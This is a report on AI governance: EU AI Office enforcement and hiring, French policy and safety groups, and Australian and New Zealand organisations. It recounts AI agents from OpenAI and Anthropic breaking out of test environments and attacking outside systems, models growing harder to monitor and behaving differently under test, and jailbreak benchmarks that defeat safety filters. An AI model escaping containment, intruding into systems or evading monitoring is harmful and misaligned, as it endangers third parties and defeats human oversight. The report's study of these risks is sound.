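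The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, but the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. This partly answers the objection of the South Korean institute's director, who did not want computing power to be the only criterion. The news site Arab48 explains that an open licence exempts a developer from some of the documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk.

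The Code of Practice turns these general duties into steps that companies can follow. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies can sign the Code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that refuse, as Meta did, must show this some other way. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, 27 companies had signed by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

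Companies that follow the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. How they should treat other risks was one of the main disputes in the drafting.

### How objections reached the text of the Code

The third draft, from March 2025, listed risks to fundamental rights only among further risks that companies might consider. Some politicians who had negotiated the Act thought this contradicted it. Benifei, the Parliament's lead negotiator, Artigas, who chaired the member states' side during the final talks, and other negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology (Benifei and Artigas, 2025). They said that companies must assess and mitigate such risks, and asked her to reject any Code that did not protect health, safety,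 fundamental rights and democracy.

Civil society groups and individual experts followed with a joint letter, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025). They complained that basic protections for fundamental rights and children were still unresolved at a late stage.

The final Code met them partway. A company must now consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole when it decides which systemic risks its model poses. But the company itself makes the first judgement on whether a threat to rights is systemic, while it has no such choice about the four named risks. The Commission made the same division in its 2026 job advertisement, seeking experts on the four risks and then on "other risks" in the five wider areas.

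The letters probably helped, since the change came within four months and went in the direction the letter writers had asked for. It is hard to credit the letters alone, because many other participants commented on the same draft and the drafters did not publish a reason for each change. An outside group with a good argument could affect the Code, but it helped a great deal that the Act's own negotiators made the same point.

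### Requests, evaluations, orders and fines

Until 2 August 2026, the Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models and relied on companies' cooperation. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models from August.

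The Office's mildest step is to talk with a company. The head of its safety unit said in early 2026 that it was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting. If talks do not produce enough, the Office can request information by simple letter or formal decision. Officials can then evaluate the model and demand access to it (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). AP reported that they may also interview a company's staff, and that the Commission had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

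If the Office has a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can order a company to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. Companies that withhold information, refuse access to a model or ignore an order can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Office also uses outside evaluators. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна* (2026) that the Office had engaged independent researchers, including specialists from METR, the Berkeley testing organisation. OpenAI had brought in METR that summer to investigate an attack by OpenAI's own agents. Few people can do this work, so a regulator and the company it supervises may end up using the same evaluators.

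### How many people work at the Office

Published counts range from 36 to more than 140.

| Date | Source | Group counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | Transformer | Whole AI Office | More than 125 |
| First half of 2026 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | Whole AI Office | More than 140 |
| First half of 2026 | Virkkunen, in Pisonero Hernández | AI safety unit | Over 40 |
| 28 July 2026 | Stan | Unit that evaluates models | 36 |
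| 31 July 2026 | AP | Additional staff to monitor companies | 38 |
| About 1 August 2026 | tportal, from Politico | AI safety unit | 37 |

Most of the gap comes from counting different groups of staff. The safety unit, which the Commission calls A3, is one of six in the Office, and other units handle work such as legal compliance and promoting European AI. A headline about 36 people enforcing the AI Act therefore leaves out the lawyers in the compliance unit, while a figure of 140 includes people who do not work on frontier models.

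The Commission's figure of over 40 for the safety unit is harder to reconcile with the 36 or 37 that journalists reported a few months later. Some people may have left, or the Commission may have counted trainees and experts on loan from national governments. AP's figure of 38 newcomers is even harder to explain. If they had all joined the safety unit, it would have had about 75 people by the autumn, but in late September the New York Times still put it at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The newcomers may have gone to other units or not yet started, or AP may have mistaken the existing team for new hires.

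Recruitment was slower than the Commission intended. It had planned to hire 35 more people by the end of 2025, which would have brought the Office to about 160. In September 2026 eight think tanks and dozens of experts signed an open letter asking for 160 by 2030. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) compares that figure with an enforcement team of 36. Growing from 36 to 160 by 2030 would mean adding about 31 people a year, with nobody leaving. In late 2024 Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had called for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone.

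The Commission expects to fill about 40 posts during 2027, close to the pace the think tanks want. But the safety and compliance units will share the new staff, and the Commission may postpone or cancel recruitment if the EU's budget does not allow it.

### Why hiring was slow

In 2025 the Office advertised salaries from about $55,000 to $120,000, well below the top pay at the British institute. Low taxes on EU staff make up part of the difference, but both employers pay far less than leading AI companies, where technical staff can earn more than a million dollars a year. The British institute has been freer to depart from normal government pay. András Baneth, a consultant on EU careers, told Transformer that the Commission's fixed pay scales leave it little room to offer more.

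Unlike the British institute, the Office can hire only EU citizens, which rules out British and Swiss researchers. Siddhi Pal of the think tank interface considered the pool of eligible candidates very small, partly because many of the best European specialists go to the United States or to other European cities.

The hiring procedure puts people off. Someone who wants one of the 2027 contract posts registers in a general database and separately tells the Office of their interest. When a post becomes free, officials search the database for good matches and may invite them to a computer-based multiple-choice test and an interview. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. Successful candidates also need two EU languages and receive a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend up to six years in total. A researcher with an offer from a company in London may not wait for this process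 to finish, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had taken other jobs while their applications were in progress.

There is also pressure to spread posts among the 27 member states. Baneth doubted that any fixed rule requires this and thought politicians wanted a range of national perspectives. Even an unwritten preference can slow a search for someone with rare skills.

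The Office had the most trouble filling the posts that might have attracted other recruits. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, and Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, stood in. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission had not appointed anyone by autumn 2025.

Petropoulos and Reddel, of the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, had warned in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* against choosing an insider as adviser. They argued that strong researchers want to work for someone they respect, and cited the American institute's hiring of Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, to lead its safety work. The Commission, however, chose Matthieu Delescluse as the unit's head. He was a long-serving official who had worked on telecommunications, roaming charges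 and technology funding, and has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct background in AI safety.

There is a case for that choice. Much of the unit's work is sending requests that will stand up in court and getting decisions through the Commission, which Delescluse knows how to do, and he can rely on specialists below him. But the argument about attracting researchers still holds, and eighteen months without a permanent head probably did more damage than his lack of a safety background.

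The unit did recruit good people. Its first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the American research organisation RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the British institute. At least two members of the Office moved to the British institute in 2025, according to LinkedIn profiles that Transformer examined. The British institute began with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million.

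The Commission gives a more favourable account. In her reply to the parliamentarian, Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency supports the Commission department to which the Office belongs. The Office can reasonably rely on such help rather than do everything itself. However, she did not say how many of the technical staff could test a frontier model.

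### Think tanks, fellowships and expert panels

Some Brussels organisations want to help the Office, others mainly want to put pressure on it, and the Future of Life Institute does both. Uuk, who leads the institute's EU policy work, has pressed for faster hiring and writes a fortnightly newsletter on the Act. The institute also runs a website that explains the Act, and it donates to the publisher of Transformer, which quoted Uuk on the Office's hiring problems and disclosed the donation.

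The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, combines research with public campaigns. In September 2025, it organised a call for international limits on the most dangerous uses of AI, together with the French safety centre CeSIA and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. According to AI Red Lines, more than 200 prominent people signed, including the economist Joseph Stiglitz and nine other Nobel laureates. Decisions in Brussels can affect Swiss companies even though Switzerland has no vote on them, which gives the Swiss think tank Pour Demain a reason to work there.

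The Centre for Future Generations tries to appeal to officials who worry more about Europe's economy than about AI risk. In its policy options for Europe, it recommends hiring AI experts and funding basic safety research alongside creating a single capital market, and it presents safety research as a way to gain influence over international standards. This may persuade more governments than a warning about extinction would, but safety could be cut first if money runs short.

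Fellowships help newcomers get into these organisations. The best known is the Talos Fellowship, which began in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Fellows take an online course on AI policy, spend time in Brussels meeting people who work on it, and can then take a paid placement of several months at a think tank. The Commission's five-month traineeships are another way in, although they cover every field of EU policy. Newcomers without EU citizenship can work for a Brussels think tank with the right permit, but they cannot move from there to the Office.

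The Act also gives outside specialists an official role through its Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts advise the Office and can alert it to a systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio is a member. By November 2026 the panel's chair was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has spent much of his career at Cambridge studying existential risk, and its vice-chair was Nicolas Moës, long a leading figure at The Future Society. The panel allows people whom the Bay Area or London communities would recognise as AI safety researchers to advise the Office officially without taking its salaries or passing its tests.

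### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The new powers took effect a few weeks after the kind of accident the Code was written to address. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had an internet connection because of a configuration mistake and got in through weak passwords or unprotected entry points.

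The Office used its powers for the first time in late August. It asked developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies, including some in China, received requests, but the Commission did not name them. A request does not mean that officials have found a breach.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), published on 14 October, presented the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic as a response to the summer's incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Virkkunen later gave a slightly different chronology, saying the August requests went to all the major companies and covered their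 safety measures, use of outside testers and monitoring of models after release. The Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions on 6 November.

The November questions, which Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* sets out, asked:

- how many incidents had happened, and which of them affected Europe;
- which models had caused them;
- what the companies had changed afterwards.

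The Commission also wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said the companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, but these did not fully inform her officials. She acknowledged in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that they had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a better-staffed regulator could still miss an incident, because it relies first on companies that may not have noticed it.

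*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these cases at all. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules while a model stays in its test environment, but considers them applicable once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

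That reading makes practical sense, since people harmed by an escaped agent will not care whether its maker had started selling it, but it is weaker legally. A company could argue that an escape does not put a model on the market, and that the exemption would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong. The July attack also happened before the Commission's powers began, although the duties on providers had applied since 2025. The Office may never need to go to court over the question if companies keep answering. By late November it had announced no breach and no fine.

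### The open letter to the European Council

In November 2026 The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged the EU's heads of government to enforce the rules fully. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell of Berkeley joined them. The signatories said systemic risk had changed sharply during the year, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities and AI systems had attacked European computers. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they wanted the Office to follow its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, to impose fines and remove models from the market.

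The signatories' most useful demand was for the EU to check what companies tell it. Under the strictest rules, companies largely report on themselves, for instance on how much computing power they use and how their models perform in tests. An official can fairly easily ask a company for a test result, but to check it, the Office needs access to the model, computers to run it on, and someone who knows how models can behave differently during tests. The demand is therefore also an argument for more technical staff. The signatories also wanted the EU to support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada had proposed, and argued that all this would benefit European companies.

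EU leaders and ministers discussed AI at separate meetings in late 2026, but neither meeting gave the AI Office more staff. The leaders met in Dublin in mid-November, according to the Armenian site mitk.am, which relayed Politico's report. On his way in, Latvia's prime minister said there were much more important questions, meaning who should represent the EU in peace talks between Russia and Ukraine. Ministers were more receptive on 1 December, when several called for a global agreement on AI safety and Hungary proposed placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories that build advanced models (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, 2026).

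### The rights groups' objection

Many digital rights organisations in Brussels support strong enforcement but fear that it will focus on escaped agents and cyberattacks. A biased model can harm people in many countries without escaping its test environment or breaking into a computer. CDT and others made a similar argument about the Code in 2025, and they had reason to repeat it in 2026, when the Office's questions to companies were mostly about that summer's incidents.

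The timetable strengthens their case. The rules on frontier models are already in force, but the EU has delayed many of those on high-risk uses of AI, such as the duty of certain users to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. That duty now applies from December 2027. More than 133 civil society organisations and experts had urged the Commission not to reopen the Act. A group of organisations protested in Amnesty International's *Safeguard the AI Act* that the changes would weaken core protections. If the Office also gave most of its attention to loss of control, people facing an unfair automated decision would have little help from the Act in the meantime.

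The Commission does not formally exclude their concerns. Its July 2026 list of systemic risks adds threats to fundamental rights to the four risks that companies must always assess, and the August requests covered copyright as well as safety. In November the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. But the forum can only advise, and a unit of about 40 people will tend to pursue the incidents that make headlines.

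Lena-Maria Böswald of interface argues that another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is better suited than the AI Act to many of the risks that ChatGPT poses to elections, children and fundamental rights. The Digital Services Act covers large online platforms and search engines. It does not regulate how developers build and train their models, so it cannot replace the AI Act. Böswald recommends that the Commission's two enforcement teams share their risk assessments, which would let the AI Office use evidence about harm to users without collecting all of it itself.

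## France: national champions, the Paris summit and its aftermath, 2023–2026

The French government wants Europe to have an AI company that can compete with the American and Chinese ones, and since 2023 its main hope has been Mistral AI. Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris that year with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. *L'entreprise 5.0*, a report for the French Senate (Michallet and Garnier, 2026), put the cost of the national AI strategy at €2.4 billion and called for a sovereign fund to avoid losing future AI champions. France also has a few AI safety organisations, small even for the field, that want binding limits on what such companies may do.

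### The dispute over the AI Act

In autumn 2023, the European Parliament and most member states were close to agreeing that the EU's AI Act should cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. At a technical meeting on 10 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any such rules, and the Parliament's negotiators left early.

About a week later the three governments proposed an alternative in a joint paper. They wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Developers of foundation models would follow codes of conduct, which the paper called "mandatory self-regulation", and publish a description of what each model could and could not do. The governments wanted no penalties at first but were willing to add some later if companies broke the codes.

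Germany also had a company to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, but Mistral made the argument most loudly. Mensch said he supported safety rules for products, but he argued that a model was only a component of a product, and that regulating it would be like regulating the programming language C because people can write malicious software in it. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was by then an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, warned that the Act could kill the company.

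Supporters of rules for models answered that a small firm building a customer-service chatbot on someone else's model cannot retrain it or inspect its training data, so only the developer can fix some faults. The comparison with C is also weak, because a finished model may already be able to help with a cyberattack, while a programming language does nothing until somebody writes a program in it.

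Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023.

| Question | French, German and Italian paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Uses of AI | Uses and models |
| Duties of model developers | A public description of each model | Binding documentation duties, plus testing and incident reports for models with systemic risk |
| Role of a code | The main rule | A voluntary way to show compliance |
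| Penalties | None at first | Fines, from August 2026 |

The three governments lost on the main point, since the duties became law. Mistral still did fairly well, because the exemption for openly licensed models suited how it had released its first models. Probably only a few American models exceeded the computing threshold for the strictest duties at the time. It is unclear how much of this was due to France, because open-source developers in other countries had also asked for the exemption.

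Macron complained a few days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce or invent, but France voted for the text in February 2024. Later that month Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Some members of the European Parliament were furious because they had heard for months that lighter rules would help Europe depend less on American companies.

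In early July 2025 Mensch signed an open letter from European business leaders asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years, but a week later his company, Mistral, said it would sign the Code of Practice.

### The French safety organisations

Most of the French organisations trace back to EffiSciences, a network that students started at the écoles normales supérieures (ENS) to steer young researchers towards pressing problems. Its members ran the first ML4Good camps and taught a course on AI safety. In March 2024 some of them founded CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, to do this work professionally. By the end of that year it had eight employees and three freelancers.

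CeSIA teaches one course at ENS Ulm in Paris and another in the MVA, a master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay that trains many of France's best machine-learning students. Both count towards a degree, and CeSIA says they were the first accredited courses in France on the safety of general-purpose AI. Students there can therefore study the subject without joining a reading group or going to an effective altruism event.

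CeSIA's technical work is on safeguards, the filters companies place around a model to catch dangerous requests. It built BELLS, a benchmark that tests the filters separately from the model. Every filter did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, tricks for getting around a model's refusals, with detection rates falling below 34.2%. CeSIA also advised French YouTubers, and one of the resulting videos had three million views. CeSIA estimated that the video reached almost 10% of French YouTube users, but this counts every view as a different person.

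CeSIA took part in drafting the Code of Practice and held round tables that included Mistral, the OECD and the French data protection and cybersecurity agencies. Its director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *les IA ne sont pas des logiciels comme les autres* that the Act required many tests for the most powerful models but that nobody had yet defined them. CeSIA (2026) set a more ambitious goal for the next 18 months, building the means to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones, and compared AI companies to the banks that assessed their own risks before 2008.

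Mistral often releases models for anyone to download, which worries CeSIA because the company can then no longer withdraw them or monitor their use. French officials tend to see open models as a way for Europe to avoid depending on American ones. Both points can be true, and how much each matters depends on how capable the model is.

Siméon Campos, a co-founder of EffiSciences, started SaferAI, which works on risk management and technical standards. By McAleese's count it is one of the larger safety organisations in continental Europe.

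PRISM Eval sells tests of how easily people can make a model misbehave. For the Paris summit it published a ranking of 41 language models, which it attacked with an AI system that kept adjusting its prompts until one worked. The system eventually got 37 of them to comply with every type of harmful request it tried. To tell these models apart, PRISM Eval also estimated how many attempts each attack took on average, and found that the hardest models took over 300 times as many as the easiest. The extra attempts give real protection to a company that can detect and ban a user after a few dozen suspicious prompts.

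Pause IA, the French counterpart of PauseAI, objects to frontier models whoever builds them, so it opposes the national-champion policy more directly than the other groups do.

### How SaferAI rates companies

SaferAI takes its method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where companies decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and then show that they stay below it. For example, an AI company might accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that its model helps somebody carry out a mass poisoning. It might also estimate that, without safeguards, a model scoring 60% on a test of laboratory skills would raise the chance to 1 in 100. Its safeguards would have to stop at least nine out of ten such attempts, and the company should commit to this before any model reaches 60%.

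In 2025 SaferAI's researchers turned this approach into 65 criteria and applied them to the safety frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it measures them and sets limits, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company is responsible. Anthropic scored highest with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, Meta with 22%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 18%. The lowest score was 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so nearly half of what SaferAI asks for did not exist anywhere in the industry. Almost no company had put a number on the risk it would tolerate or said at what point it would pause development.

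These scores measure what companies write down. A company could publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or test its models carefully and publish little. SaferAI also chose the criteria itself, and a company that manages risk differently will do badly on them.

Mistral was not among the twelve because it had published no framework, although it had promised one at the Seoul summit in 2024. In the summer of 2026, a panel of seven specialists ranked it last of nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, behind xAI and three Chinese developers, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Anthropic and OpenAI came first and second, as they had in SaferAI's assessment.

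Mistral replied that the ranking penalises companies whose models people can download, because the businesses that adopt such models choose their own safety controls. That fairly describes how its customers work, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai also release many downloadable models, and all three ranked higher. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that Mistral had not answered the questionnaire, unlike most of the other companies. Its low rank may partly reflect how little it disclosed.

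### INESIA, the state network

The French government announced an AI safety institute, INESIA, just before the summit in February 2025. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) lists four members: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team of digital regulation experts. The government created no new legal body. The members employ the staff, and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate and the office that coordinates national security steer the work.

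Building INESIA from existing organizations was quick and cheap, and it used people who already knew how to test products and attack computer systems. But it also means that INESIA has no jobs of its own to apply for, unlike the British institute, and that its projects compete with the members' other duties. CeSIA had been advising the government on the plan and had expected LNE to set up the institute.

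INESIA took a year to publish its programme. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes eleven projects for 2026 and 2027. Four support regulation, for example by giving testing tools to the 16 or more French authorities that enforce the AI Act. Three others concern systemic risks, AI agents and France's place in the international network of institutes. INESIA wants to form its own view of the dangers because, as LeMagIT notes, the public generally has to rely on what developers say about the most serious ones, such as biological weapons.

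### The Paris summit

France called its summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit, whereas Britain had called its 2023 meeting at Bletchley Park the AI Safety Summit. The French summit had five themes: AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, did not want it to focus only on risks.

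French safety groups tried to influence the agenda from outside. The report to the organisers cited CeSIA's contribution to the expert consultation 11 times, and CeSIA's round tables became an official side event. Yoshua Bengio's team published the first International AI Safety Report less than two weeks before the leaders met. But the summit itself was mostly about investment. Macron announced €109 billion of planned private spending on AI in France, and governments, foundations and companies started Current AI, a fund for public-interest projects, with $400 million.

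About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the summit's final declaration, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI and included "safe" as one adjective in a list. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" and attacked European regulation. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found too little in it on national security and the practical details of global governance. Safety researchers who disliked the declaration were thus closer to Britain's position than to France's.

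Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity". CeSIA later concluded, in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, that it had produced no significant progress on international coordination about risks. In the organisers' view, they had brought China, India and many poorer countries into a discussion that wealthy countries had dominated, attracted a great deal of money, and shown that Europe meant to compete. Macron told the summit that Europe and France would "accelerate".

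The critics were right about the text, but the summit had one useful effect on safety. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the time of the Paris meeting, and several, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, did so shortly before it. SaferAI later rated these frameworks, among others. The French company Mistral missed the deadline. The next summit, in New Delhi in 2026, also left the word "safety" out of its title.

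### What the French public thinks

In the spring of 2026 CeSIA published a poll it had commissioned from the French polling company OpinionWay. Eight percent of respondents wanted to accelerate AI development in France and Europe, while 42% wanted to slow it down sharply or pause it temporarily. Asked what should come first, 62% chose "safety, rights and ethics" and 21% "performance and innovation". Some 78% worried that AI could help people design chemical or biological weapons, and 75% feared losing control of some systems.

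CeSIA's article doesn't give the poll's sample size or dates, and it quotes only fragments of the questions. If OpinionWay asked about 1,000 people, as is usual for national polls in France, the margin of error on the 42% would be about three points, far too small to explain the gaps. The wording matters more than the sampling error. The 62% comes from a question that offered three options nearly everyone approves of and two that sound like a company's goals. People who want their medical software to be both safe and good had to pick one.

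The headline that everyone agrees in opposing acceleration also goes too far. The 8% and 42% add up to only half of the respondents, so the other half must have preferred something else or had no opinion. They may want AI to continue at its present speed or to slow a little. CeSIA also groups a strong slowdown with a temporary pause, although many people who would accept a slowdown might reject a pause.

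Commissioned polls also tend to include questions the client hopes to use, and CeSIA was recruiting staff that May to close what it called the gap between citizens and institutions. Other polls had similar but milder results. Toluna Harris (2025), a survey of 1,025 people apparently made for Google and the consultancy Euralia, found that the French think AI is essential for economic competitiveness but do not treat it as a priority. Confrontations Europe (2025), a think tank, reported that 60% expected AI to be good for companies and 47% for society, while one in seven had no opinion. There is good evidence that the French are wary of AI, but the evidence that they want to stop it comes mainly from CeSIA's poll, where fewer than half chose a strong slowdown or a pause.

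### French policy after the 2026 incidents

French leaders talked about AI very differently after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, but they were slower to sign joint appeals about it. France did not sign a call by leaders from more than twenty countries on 21 September 2026 for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Two days later, it presided over the United Nations Security Council session at which Sam Altman and Amodei spoke. At the session, its foreign minister warned of abilities in advanced models that nobody had anticipated.

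On 14 October Macron devoted an entire meeting of the defence council, which normally decides on nuclear deterrence and intelligence, to AI. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* points out that the practical rules were stuck in parliament, in a cybersecurity bill that would require some 15,000 organisations to meet security standards and report serious incidents within 24 hours. The EU's deadline for the bill had passed two years earlier, the Commission had taken France to court, and the National Assembly had again dropped the bill from its agenda the day before the planned debate.

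The main French initiative is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Macron presented on 9 November after a meeting of about 50 leaders, executives and researchers. Six countries signed it: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. So did ten companies, including Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), from Paraguay, lists the companies' other main commitments:

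- to tell the public what their models can do and what risks they know of;
- to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models;
- to set up ways of shutting them down;
- to strengthen internal oversight.

Governments, for their part, promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale harm.

This text is far more specific about safety than the 2025 declaration and, unlike in 2025, companies signed it, but it has a tenth as many countries behind it. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain and Japan are not on the list either, although their leaders took part. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that no official EU representative was among the participants, which is odd because France relies on EU law for most of its powers over AI companies. The Government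 of the Netherlands lists the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as a diplomatic statement, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce it.

Among French safety organisations, SaferAI signed the Call, according to ABC Color's *Macron pide prohibir "ciertos usos" de la IA* (2026), but CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. SaferAI can use a common evaluation framework even if it is voluntary, because companies will need someone to define good risk management. CeSIA wants to replace voluntary commitments, so another set of them falls short of its aim.

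Macron himself has gone further in speeches. In a video that the Ukrainian news site Focus reported in November, he said AI models should undergo audits and certification before release, much as toys do. He also praised Mistral as one of the few companies in the world building frontier models. Requiring certification before release would be stricter than the AI Act, which lets companies release general-purpose models without approval. Toy certification is less strict than it sounds, however, because EU law usually lets toy makers certify their own products if they follow official standards. Nobody has yet agreed on such standards for frontier models.

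In November LNE joined the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone in a consortium that will help the AI Office test the cyberattack abilities of advanced models, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. If the tests become compulsory, they will apply to Mistral too, and France will have to decide whether it still wants the company exempt. Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so that decision will probably fall to his successor, who takes office in May 2027.

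## Australia and New Zealand, 2022–2026

Australia has no company like Mistral to protect, and its government mostly wants American AI companies to invest there on terms that Australians will accept. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, called a shortage of trust the greatest threat to the country's success with AI, ahead of any shortage of talent, money or energy. Australia's few AI safety campaigners care more about catastrophic risks than about adoption, and several hold more than one role. Because they speak English, it is easy for them to work with people in London and the Bay Area, and tempting to move there.

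### Organisations in Australia

AI Safety ANZ does most of the field-building. Kyriacos set it three goals: more and better-trained people, networks to support them, and jobs and organisations in the region that would not otherwise exist. The third is the hardest, because people who finish a course such as TARA, its technical training programme, have few local employers to apply to.

Good Ancestors works on policy and gets its main grants from abroad. Its chief executive, Greg Sadler, is also the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, a campaign that has organized several appeals to the government.

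The Gradient Institute, a Sydney charity, has a broader remit and closer ties to officials. In 2025 it helped write the government's Guidance for AI Adoption in under six months. The institute says the guidance is now the official advice on AI for Australian businesses and that public colleges use it in their teaching. It also published a report on the risks of several AI agents working together, which the Prague group ACS also studies.

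Soroush Pour's start-up, Harmony Intelligence, has staff in Australia and the United States and tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, bioterrorism and loss of control. Singular learning theory, the mathematical approach presented at the Tokyo conferences, also has followers in Australia. Daniel Murfet worked on it at the University of Melbourne and helped start Timaeus, an international research group that uses the theory to study how a neural network's abilities develop during training.

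Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland surveys public opinion on AI. His colleague Alexander Saeri also directs a project on AI risk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Good Ancestors, Harmony Intelligence and the Gradient Institute contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*. A scientist from CSIRO, the national research agency, represented Australia on the report's advisory panel.

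The Australian branch of PauseAI keeps a public log of its lobbying. Early in 2026 a few volunteers wrote to business associations and a member of parliament, and talked about extinction risk with OpenAI and Microsoft staff at an event in Parliament House. They also presented their views at a careers event run by AI Safety ANZ and a group called Responsible AI Development. The log lists these contacts but not whether they changed anyone's mind.

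### New Zealand

AI Safety ANZ also covers New Zealand, but the best-documented safety work there comes from an industry body, the AI Forum New Zealand. It was one of 80 organisations invited to comment on the first International AI Safety Report. Because the draft was confidential, the forum formed an eight-person subcommittee. Most members came from companies, including the telecoms firm Spark and the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. Michael Witbrock of the University of Auckland was the only member listed with a university.

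The subcommittee stressed education and awareness as ways to build trust in and acceptance of AI, which is close to Charlton's position but not to Good Ancestors'. New Zealand also had no representative when the directors of the international network of AI safety institutes met in Vancouver in 2025. Its researchers can join Australian programmes, but they have less access to government testing at home.

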